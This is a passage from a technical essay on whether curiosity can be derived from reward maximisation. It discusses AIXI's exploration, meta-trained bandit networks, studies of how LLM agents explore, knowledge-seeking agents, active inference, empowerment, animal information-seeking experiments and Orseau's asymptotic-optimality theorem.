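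Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. "Never" still has its weight of 1/2, and all the later starting steps together have a weight of 1/204. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 102/103 and 1/103. Even if the next try were certain to succeed in all the cases where the action will ever pay, it would be worth at most

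$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1\approx 0.455.$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent stays with the safe action. Waiting doesn't change the result, since the bound already counts every later starting step as a success.

Cohen and colleagues' bound also shows when a failure is enough to end the experiments, although they don't calculate the best policy exactly. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, another try can be worthwhile only if the probability of success is above $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this threshold is 1/11. After a failed try at step $t$, the probability that the risky action will ever yield a reward is $1/(t+3)$, so a failure at step 9 is enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold falls to 1/101, and the agent might experiment until a failure at about step 99. An agent that cares only about the present reward has a threshold of 1/2 and never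 tries the risky action. Instrumental curiosity therefore depends on the horizon, as planning does.

The agent stops trying the risky action while it still estimates about a one per cent chance that the action will ever be rewarded. If the action starts to produce reward at step 150, the agent will receive half the reward it could have from then on, and it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI too may stop exploring, depending on its prior and what it has observed, and they consider this reasonable when further exploration is risky. Others have proved that Bayes-optimal agents can explore too little to find the best behaviour in some environments.

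*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) states that AIXI, unlike an agent that receives a bonus for novelty, "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. The example shows that how certain it must be depends on how much reward it could lose by running the next experiment. AIXI may keep testing at a one per cent chance of success if it would lose little reward, but it may decline a test that could destroy it even when it still knows almost nothing.

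### Networks that learned to explore from reward

The same reasoning applies to any agent that maximises its average reward over a known range of environments. For small problems, researchers can calculate the ideal behaviour and compare a trained network with it. A standard test is the *bandit*, an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each paying out with its own fixed but unknown probability. A player who always pulls the arm with the best record so far may never discover that another arm is better.

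In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on two-armed bandits, with a new bandit every twenty pulls. They trained the networks only to maximize total discounted reward. As with networks trained to predict by minimizing log loss, the best possible network is Bayes-optimal, and its prior is the distribution from which the bandits are drawn.

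These bandits have an exact solution, which gives each arm a score called the Gittins index. The score reflects both the arm's expected payoff and the value of the information from another pull. The ideal player pulls the arm with the highest score. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much reward as this player, and separate training runs produced much the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the trained network and the ideal player. The ideal player needs to remember only how often each arm has given a reward and how often it has not. They trained small additional networks to translate this record into the trained network's memory state and back. The translated states led to similar actions. But the states were often about as easy to translate before the main network was trained as after, so the evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly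 from the actions. The evidence about behaviour is stronger, because in these problems training for reward alone produced about as much exploration as the theory prescribes.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) investigated what such training requires. They expected exploration to appear when the same task recurs, the agent remembers earlier attempts, and its training credits an action for reward in later attempts. They adapted a language model with three billion parameters to estimate the value of each action, and gave it no bonus for exploring. They tested it on three-armed bandits and on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more reward for reaching it sooner. In the scores below, 0 is a random player and 1 is a player that knows the task. Memory is measured in tokens, the units in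 which the model reads its history.

| Setting | Bandits | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

On the bandits in the first row, the network also beat *Thompson sampling*, which scored 0.614. This method draws one hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current probabilities, acts as if it were true, and draws again after each update. Rentschler and Roberts had expected this result, because Thompson sampling is designed to do well in the long run and these tasks are short.

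The near-zero scores support the theory less than they seem to. When each bandit lasts for only one episode, no agent can do better than guess, and without memory, no agent can use its earlier results. Information has value only if it can affect a later choice, so it has no value to any agent under either change.

In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the network to value only the reward of the current episode. More surprisingly, its score on the bandits hardly fell. An agent with such a short horizon has no instrumental reason to explore, as the example with the safe and risky actions shows. Yet this agent varied its actions at first and did so less as it gained experience.

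Rentschler and Roberts attribute the network's exploration to fluctuations in its value estimates, which vary with the details of its history. When an arm has been pulled only a few times, its estimated value may be high in one trial and low in another, as if the network had drawn it at random from the plausible values. Choosing the arm with the highest estimate then resembles Thompson sampling. As evidence accumulates, the fluctuations shrink and the network consistently chooses the best arm. Rentschler and Roberts call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and admit that they have no theory to establish it. If they are right, the bandit network explored because of useful noise, and its good score is not evidence of instrumental curiosity.

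Frozen Lake is a better test because finding a distant goal takes a sequence of exploratory moves. The network's score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 when training no longer rewarded early moves for what they made possible in later episodes, though some exploration remained.

Another weakness of the experiment is that all the training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the researchers had supplied the exploration needed to discover what each action does. They also filled the network's memory with records of random actions before each test. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from reward how to explore a new task if someone else has already explored similar tasks for it. Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned from the results of their own actions, though in a much simpler setting.

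### Do language models explore?

Large language models often work as agents, and people can simply ask them to maximise a reward. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this with three search games, each with limited queries. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In another, it explores a tree where some branches offer good rewards early and little later, while others start low and improve steadily. In the third, it looks for settings of hidden switches that satisfy as many unknown conditions as possible.

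The models were compared with short rules of thumb, such as spreading 80 per cent of the queries over the whole curve and using the rest near the best point found. In the main comparison, none of the models beat the simple rule in any game. On the tree with 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the maximum reward and the simple rule reached 94 per cent. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 per cent and the simple rule 97 per cent. The models tended to settle on an early find and use their remaining queries close to it.

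This alone doesn't show that the models undervalue information. The researchers designed the games with traps, and a player who expected ordinary curves and trees might reasonably have stopped looking sooner. The researchers also found that the models did better with the same number of queries divided among several independent attempts. On these games, dividing the queries can't beat the best possible single attempt, so the models weren't making the best use of their queries in single attempts. But the reason could still be what they expected to find.

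Similar behaviour appears in simpler settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language agents chose 50 times between two peers of unequal ability. Most committed to one within a few rounds and never reconsidered, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, a 2026 study of models playing two-armed bandits, reports too little exploration both when the arms were equally good and when one gave a reward three times as often. Raising the randomness of the models' output made their choices look more varied but didn't change the underlying strategy. Random variation helps an agent explore efficiently only if it shrinks as evidence comes in, as in Thompson sampling.

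A model also brings expectations from its training. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms names that suggested how much reward each would give. The models explored less when the names were informative, which helped them if the names matched the rewards and hurt them badly if they did not. A Bayesian agent with a confident prior would also explore less, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect. But a rational agent should still stop relying on a misleading name once enough evidence contradicts it.

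The most detailed study so far, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to separate what models intend from what they achieve. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of laboratory results. The models had to find good proteins, catalysts or reaction conditions by proposing a few experiments at a time over ten rounds. They mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, but their proposals stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt. A stronger stated intention to explore wasn't associated with more unusual proposals, and telling the models to explore made no difference. The models also changed their beliefs too much in response to new data, so attachment to earlier beliefs can't explain their narrow search.

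Akke and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the models' competence, not their preferences. In support of this, giving the models a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate moved their choices part of the way towards those of statistical methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the list of past experiments from the prompt, leaving the data available only through the tool, the models' proposals became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling. The added exploration did not clearly improve their results, because local search works well on some of the problems.

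These findings show that deriving curiosity from reward assumes an agent that wants later reward can also work out which observations would change its beliefs enough to change its choices. AIXI can always do this because its definition includes the whole calculation. A real system may pursue reward and intend to explore, yet be unable to tell where the useful information is. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, so later ones may be better at this.

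Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language agent for success in a single attempt, which gives it no reason to gather information for the next one. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on series of up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection and tried again. Each attempt earned credit for its own reward plus the rewards of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The table compares the model's success rates with those of the best ordinary method, with both trained on the same number of recorded attempts.

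| Task | Training | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Series of attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | Single attempts | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Online shopping | Series of attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Series of attempts | 42.4% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, the model did worse at first and much better later, as expected of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. Its attempts were also more varied than those of the models trained on single attempts. But it had also practised using its own reflections, which probably explains some of the improvement. The Sokoban result suggests this too, since the whole board is visible and a failed attempt can reveal only an error in the plan, not a hidden fact. *METTA* (Najar,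 Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows the search more clearly. Its agent was trained over whole series of episodes in mazes where only the goal brings reward, and it moved on to new regions in later episodes and repeated fewer of its earlier routes.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much later attempts count. Agents did best with a factor of about 0.9 in Minesweeper, where clicks in one attempt reveal mines that stay in place for the next, and about 0.6 in the other two tasks. Giving more weight to the future therefore did not always produce a more successful agent.

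## Curiosity as a goal in itself

An agent with only instrumental curiosity seeks information only when it is useful. Suppose a sealed box holds a red or a blue marble, and the colour will never affect the agent's reward. AIXI expects the same reward from its later actions whichever colour it finds, so the two sides of Good's inequality are equal and looking has no value. If opening the box would reduce its reward at all, AIXI leaves it shut. An agent with *intrinsic curiosity* would give up some reward to learn the colour.

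AIXI is never quite certain that the colour is irrelevant, because its prior gives some weight to programs in which a blue marble leads to reward later. It might therefore open the box if doing so meant giving up little enough reward. This is still instrumental curiosity, and a longer horizon would only produce more of it. To want to know the colour for its own sake, the agent needs a different goal, which Hutter's principle of maximising expected reward doesn't supply.

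*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of universal agents, describes a *utility agent*, which calculates a score from its history instead of receiving a reward from the environment. The rest of the theory, including the mixture and the look-ahead, can stay the same. If the score measures knowledge, the result is a *knowledge-seeking agent*.

### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

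The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed the first such agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because someone has to supply its rewards. His agent's only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, and he placed it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI".

In one version, the agent seeks observations that it considers improbable. An observation with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, and the average surprise is the *entropy*. For an agent that plans up to cycle $m$, the value of a policy is

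$$V^{\pi}_{\text{ent}}(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[-\log_2 \xi(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m})\right].$$

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with *information gain*:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{IG}}(h_{<k}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h_{<k})\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\log_2\frac{\nu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m})}{\xi(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m})}\right].$$

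The fraction compares one environment's forecast with the mixture's. It is far from 1 when the environments disagree about what will happen, which is when an observation can help tell them apart. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture, in which the value is how much the agent expects the entropy of its beliefs to fall.

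Rearranging the two formulas shows how they are related:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{ent}} = V^{\pi}_{\text{IG}} + \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h_{<k})\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[-\log_2 \nu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m})\right].$$

The last term is noise, the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. The table splits the entropy of a few observations into these two parts. The last row uses the earlier weather example, with the two hypotheses at their original weights.

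| Observation | Entropy | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each toss of a coin known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| First look into a box with two equally likely fixed contents | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Second look into the same box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it rains tomorrow | 0.88 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.61 bits |

An entropy-seeker would keep tossing the coin indefinitely, while an information-seeker would ignore the coin and look into the box only once. In a deterministic world there is no noise, so the two agents value the same things.

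The universal prior complicates this because some of its programs stop responding, so its probabilities add up to less than one. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe two worlds that an agent can tell apart only by taking action α, which gets a response 10 per cent of the time. Action β gets a response half the time, but the same one in both worlds. Without a correction, the entropy formula scores α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so the agent prefers the action that teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives α a score of 1 bit and β a score of zero.

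### What knowledge-seekers learn

Leike and Hutter report that both agents eventually do as well as possible by their own standards in every deterministic computable environment. Orseau and colleagues prove that, in noisy environments, the information-seeker learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this for AIXI.

The earlier door example shows why the two agents behave differently. If the door brought no reward, AIXI might stop after two pushes and never settle whether program B or program C is right. The information-seeker still has 0.92 bits to gain, so it pushes in cycle 3, when B predicts that the door will open and C predicts that it won't, and finds out which is right. It would not push in cycle 4 to find out, because both programs predict a shut door then.

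Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, because a trap would prevent it from learning anything more. But what counts as a trap depends on the goal. For an information-seeker, Hutter's "heaven" and "hell" are equally bad, because after one cycle neither has anything left to discover. Like any agent, an information-seeker can avoid only the traps that its beliefs give it some reason to expect.

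According to *AIXIjs*, one motive for studying these agents is that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the class of environments and the prior. The value of an observation depends on that prior. If it gives one of the box's two possible contents a probability of 0.99, the first look is worth only 0.08 bits. The agent also still needs a horizon, either a final cycle or a discount. Its uncertainty under the universal prior is infinite, so without a horizon the amount it can expect to learn has no limit and the formula no longer ranks its policies.

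Orseau described another advantage of curiosity over reward in an interview with MIRI, a research institute for AI safety, published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He argued that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge. It would already know anything it planted there. This argument works for information gain but not for entropy in a noisy world, where an agent can produce as much surprise as it likes by tossing coins.

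A knowledge-seeker uses what it knows only to learn more. If it found out how to cure a disease, it would cure patients only if that taught it something. It is a limited answer to whether curiosity can be derived, because it is built to maximise information gain, so its curiosity is assumed. The theorems address how well this goal works, not why an agent should have it. Adding some of the knowledge-seeker's behaviour to a reward-maximiser can repair the reward-maximiser's lack of exploration, as the next section explains.

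### Rewarding compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a reason in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), which summarises work on artificial curiosity that he began in 1990. His agent stores its whole history and spends part of its computing time looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives an internal reward in proportion to the number of bits saved:

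$$r_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{before}}(h) - L_{\text{after}}(h).$$

Here $L(h)$ is the length of the encoded history, measured before and after the improvement. The agent then chooses actions it expects to lead to more such savings.

Suppose the agent has stored a million digits of π without recognising them. At about 3.3 bits per digit, they take up 3.3 million bits. When the agent discovers that a program of a few thousand bits can print them, it gets a large reward once, but more digits of π would bring no further reward.

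Schmidhuber compares two agents with cameras, one sitting in the dark and the other in front of a screen full of white noise. The first can soon predict everything it sees and the second can never predict anything, so neither makes any progress. Both get bored, although an agent that sought entropy would find the screen rewarding. He similarly advises against choosing a song you have just heard ten times, or one so strange that you can't make out any regularity in it.

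Compression progress resembles information gain, but Schmidhuber's agent, unlike AIXI, can learn more from old data through further computation alone. Its largest rewards may come long after the observations, as when a physicist finds a new law that explains old measurements.

Schmidhuber accepts that a universal agent such as AIXI would discover curiosity by itself to the extent that curiosity helps it. He still sees a reason to build curiosity into real agents, because they can perform only a limited number of operations per second. If rewards are rare, learning from scratch that exploration is useful may take an enormous amount of computation, which a built-in drive avoids.

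This gives intrinsic curiosity an instrumental justification, but only from the designer's point of view. The designer wants the agent to solve problems, and makes it value discovery for its own sake because that should help. Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". He also claims that the same drive accounts for art, music and jokes, but his arguments for this are informal.

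### Does curiosity fall out of a formula?

Supporters of *active inference*, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, argue that curiosity need not be added separately, because the single quantity that the agent minimises already contains an information term.

Active inference has no separate reward. A goal takes the form of a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$ over observations, which is high for the observations the agent prefers. The agent also has predictions $Q$ about future observations $o$ and about the hidden state $x$ of the world. Its *expected free energy* under policy $\pi$, for one future step, is

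$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln Q(x\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\right].$$

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show the usual expansion. Replacing $\tilde p(o,x)$ with $\tilde p(o)\,Q(x\mid o)$ turns the formula into

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln \tilde p(o)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[D\big(Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\pi)\big)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is low if the agent expects to get what it prefers. The second is the expected information gain about the hidden state. It is subtracted, so an agent that minimises $G$ seeks information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls this term an especially salient difference from ordinary planning for reward.

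Suppose an agent choosing between the coin and the box has no preference among the outcomes, so $\tilde p$ is 1/2 for each. The first term is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for both options. The coin gives no information about any hidden state, so its total is 0.69. The box gives one bit of information, or 0.69 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms), so its total is zero and the agent opens it.

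But the result depends on which formula one starts from, and Millidge and colleagues doubt that the usual one is the natural choice. The theory's basic quantity is the free energy of the present moment, which compares the world model with the agent's beliefs *after* an observation. Applying it unchanged to the future gives

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln Q(x\mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\right],$$

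which differs from $G$ only in having $Q(x\mid o)$ where $G$ has $Q(x\mid\pi)$. When Millidge and colleagues expand $F$, the information gain appears with the opposite sign, so they conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. Their expansion uses a different preference term from the one above. With the same substitution as before, the information gain cancels and only the preference is left, so the agent is indifferent between coin and box. It isn't curious in either case.

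They also prove that $G$ equals $F$ minus the information gain, so expected free energy includes curiosity "by construction", as they put it. They suggest instead minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective is easier to motivate, and expanding it gives the same information term.

An information term in an expansion doesn't guarantee curious behaviour, though, since another term may cancel its effect. With the substitution used above, the new quantity simplifies to $D(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o))$, which depends only on how closely the predicted observations match the desired ones. The match is perfect for both the coin and the box, so this agent too has no reason to prefer the box.

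Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, take expected free energy as given and ask what kind of agent minimises it. For problems in which an agent can make observations, at some loss of reward, before it commits to a final action, they prove that minimising expected free energy leads to the same choices as maximising reward plus information gain in nats. The weight on information gain is exactly 1, and they regard it as derived, whereas other methods require tuning it for each task.

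In this derivation, the weight of information gain relative to reward depends on the units of reward. Suppose that looking into a box reduces reward by 0.5 units and that the contents don't affect reward. The agent gains 0.69 nats of information by looking, so it looks. If all rewards are expressed in units a tenth as large, looking reduces reward by 5 units but still gains only 0.69 nats, so the agent leaves the box shut. A pure reward-maximiser makes the same choices in either unit. In active inference proper, the strength of the preferences in $\tilde p$ determines the weight in the same way, and the modeller has to choose that strength.

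Their experiments fit this reading. In a grid world with 64 squares, the agent succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for a reward-only planner with the same horizon. The benefit is large, but one would expect an information bonus to help a planner when the information becomes useful only beyond its horizon. A weight of 1 on the bonus brought the most reward in two of the five environments where they varied the weight. In the other three, a weight of 0.5 did better, and in one of these the agent clearly explored too much.

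### The empowerment argument

Hutter's own framework has a similar derivation. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that universal AI has an intrinsic drive towards *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe. As Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it, empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between actions and later observations:

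$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a\,;o).$$

If an agent can reliably bring about any one of four different observations, its empowerment is two bits. If every action has the same result, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment differs from information gain because an agent that knows its world perfectly can have high empowerment but nothing left to learn.

Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions instead of searching ahead. One step in their argument is the theorem that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Catt and colleagues had already proved this theorem under their own assumptions, and it does not involve empowerment.

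The next step is a reinterpretation. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, with a weight $\lambda$, which compares the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the agent's prediction $\zeta$ of its own behaviour. They acknowledge that $\lambda = 0$ gives the original agent. They then show that an estimate of the mutual information, which they call variational empowerment, can take the form

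$$\mathcal{E}_{\phi} = I(\text{actions}\,;\text{future}) - D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta),$$

with the divergence added up over the steps considered. As Self-AIXI learns to predict itself, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a shrinking divergence makes the estimate more accurate without increasing the mutual information being estimated. Suppose an agent receives the highest possible reward for as long as it stays in a locked cell where its actions have no effect. AIXI would go in and stay. Self-AIXI would come to predict this perfectly, so the divergence would be zero and variational empowerment, in Hayashi and Takahashi's sense, would be at its maximum, even though the agent would have no control over anything it observed.

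To calculate the added term, the agent would need to know the optimal policy, which is what it is trying to find. The paper makes $\lambda$ positive in one passage and negative in another. With a positive $\lambda$, the rule as written penalises the actions that the optimal policy favours more strongly than the agent's self-prediction does.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which leaves the agent more options. AIXI may well choose the region with more options, because more options often mean more reward later. This motive is instrumental, since nothing in AIXI's definition would make it prefer options that could never bring any reward.

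Kiefer also describes the *maximum occupancy principle*, according to which an agent's basic drive is to go through as many different actions and states as it can, and food matters because a starved agent can do nothing more. This theory reverses the usual explanation by deriving reward-seeking from a drive to explore, so curiosity need not be derived from reward. But this drive favours unpredictability. If unpredictable events in the world count towards it, the agent will value tossing a fair coin, just as the entropy-seeker does.

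### Paying for useless information

All these formulas describe agents that someone could build. Whether existing creatures want information for its own sake is an empirical question.

In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave two thirsty macaques drinks of water that were large or small at random. A few seconds before each drink, the monkeys could choose between a target that led to a symbol revealing the drink's size and one that led to a symbol unrelated to it. The choice didn't affect the size of the drink or when it arrived, but both monkeys strongly preferred the informative target. The dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

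But the information was free, and Good's theorem is consistent with taking free information that is useless. A reward-maximiser could pick either target. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which subjects must give up some reward to get information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin found in 2015 that monkeys give up water to learn the outcome of a gamble early. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Daniel Bennett and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with 80 people, who could pay to learn the result of a lottery in advance. They often paid considerable sums, even though paying didn't change their chances of winning.

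Pigeons will give up food to find out sooner whether food is coming. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) let pigeons choose between an option that delivered food half the time with no advance signal and one that delivered food only a fifth of the time, but with a coloured light that showed straight away whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the second option.

These animals neither maximised food or water nor behaved like the knowledge-seeking agents. Once a monkey understands the task, each drink is equally likely to be large or small, and learning the size early teaches the monkey nothing about how its world works. An information-seeker would therefore be indifferent between the targets. An entropy-seeker would choose the uninformative one, because a random symbol followed by a random drink contains two bits of surprise, while a symbol that reveals the drink contains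 only one. The monkeys wanted to end their uncertainty sooner, and Bennett and colleagues model their human subjects as having much the same motive.

Curiosity also depends on the content of the news. Caroline Charpentier and colleagues (2018) found that people were keener to learn the outcome of lotteries they might win than of lotteries in which they might lose, even though both kinds of outcome can carry the same number of bits. Perhaps people enjoy looking forward to a win they know is coming, in which case part of what looks like curiosity is a desire for pleasant anticipation.

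Other experiments come closer to curiosity about the world. Johnny King Lau and colleagues (2020) showed people magic tricks and offered to reveal how the tricks worked if they would risk an electric shock. Many accepted the risk. The secret of a trick is fixed, like the contents of a box, and probably few of these people expected to profit from learning it.

In 2024 Bromberg-Martin and colleagues reported that monkeys and humans trade off information against other rewards in very similar ways. They also found neurons in the lateral habenula, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, whose activity combines both kinds of reward into a single value. Brains therefore seem to work roughly like agents that add an information bonus to reward, although the bonus is not simply a number of bits.

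### Curiosity as evolution's shortcut

Animals may seek useless information in a laboratory because similar information is useful in the wild. Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik (2015) argued this about starlings, which show a preference like that of the pigeons. In the wild, a bird that learns early that it will get no food can leave and search somewhere else. In the laboratory it has to wait, so the information is useless, but the bird still prefers to have it.

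Rachit Dubey and Tom Griffiths developed a general version in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020). They propose that a rational agent should explore whatever would most increase the usefulness of its knowledge, and that human curiosity is a mechanism for approximating this. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent will need to know about thing $i$, and $c_i$ its confidence in what it knows about it. The value of its knowledge is then

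$$V = \sum_i p_i\,c_i.$$

Suppose an agent's confidence about a thing grows with exposure $n$ as $1-e^{-n}$, quickly at first and then more slowly. A little more exposure then adds value at the rate $p_i\,e^{-n}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the agent will need thing $i$. If the agent is equally likely to need everything, this rate is highest at $n=0$, so it should be most curious about things it has never met. But if it is more likely to need things it has met often, so that $p_i$ grows in proportion to $n$, the rate is proportional to $n\,e^{-n}$. This peaks at $n=1$, so the agent should be most curious about things that are somewhat familiar. Psychologists had long disagreed about which pattern describes human curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths argue that each is right for a different kind of environment, and in their experiments people's curiosity changed with the environment as they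 had predicted.

This explanation makes curiosity instrumental for evolution, as Schmidhuber's argument makes it instrumental for an engineer, but not for the animal itself. People like sweet things because sugar fed their ancestors, but someone who puts sweetener in coffee wants the taste and knows that the sweetener contains no energy. Similarly, Bennett and colleagues' subjects paid for information that they knew would not change their winnings.

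An agent's response to learning that some information is useless can help distinguish the two kinds of curiosity. AIXI would no longer give up reward for the tip about the coming drink once it was confident that the tip never helped. The monkeys kept choosing the tip even after plenty of practice. Dubey and Griffiths' results complicate this contrast, because a fixed taste for novelty would not adjust to the structure of a new task. People seem both to want information even when it is useless and to have some ability to direct that curiosity towards what they are likely to need.

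## When a reward-maximiser explores too little, and the cost of exploring more

AIXI may stop exploring while it still assigns a small probability to finding something better, as the agent with the safe and the risky action did. Judging whether an agent loses anything important by stopping requires a standard suited to agents that begin in ignorance. One such standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the agent to eventually do as well as is possible from its current position. Requiring it to match an agent that knew its environment from the start would be too strict, because one uninformed choice between Hutter's "heaven" and "hell" can permanently determine what rewards are available. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

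A policy $\pi$ is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, its shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if only the average shortfall has to shrink to zero:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\right]\to 0.$$

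Suppose a bandit's better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and its worse arm does so with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls the worse arm only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 bad pulls in the first million cycles. Bad pulls become so rare that its average shortfall tends to zero, so it meets the weak standard here. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is at least 0.033 below the best possible value at each bad pull, and these pulls never stop, so it fails the strong standard.

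Both versions compare the agent with the best policy after the history it has actually had. An agent in hell therefore passes, because nothing it could do there would be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that destroys itself in its first cycle is also asymptotically optimal. The standard's main attraction is that it doesn't refer to a prior, which is why Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for the general problem.

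### Orseau's theorem

Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayes-optimal agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class, whatever its prior.

Leike's thesis presents the proof using an environment with two actions. Staying at home gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. Leaving home in cycle $t$ starts a trip that gives no reward and lasts so long that the rewards after it carry at most $1/t$ of the total weight. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a trip that starts in cycle 1,000 lasts 688 cycles.

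If AIXI made such trips forever, the true value of its position at each departure would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. AIXI's forecasts of its own reward converge to the truth, so at late departures it would expect almost nothing. But it can always stay at home, which yields 0.5 in this environment, and this environment's weight never falls below its initial $w$, because its predictions are never wrong. AIXI's best plan therefore always has an expected value of at least $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so after some cycle AIXI never leaves home again.

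A second environment behaves like the first up to that cycle, but afterwards leaving home gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it stays at home in the second too. From then on, it gets 0.5 per cycle when it could get 1. Its average shortfall therefore approaches 0.5, and it fails both standards.

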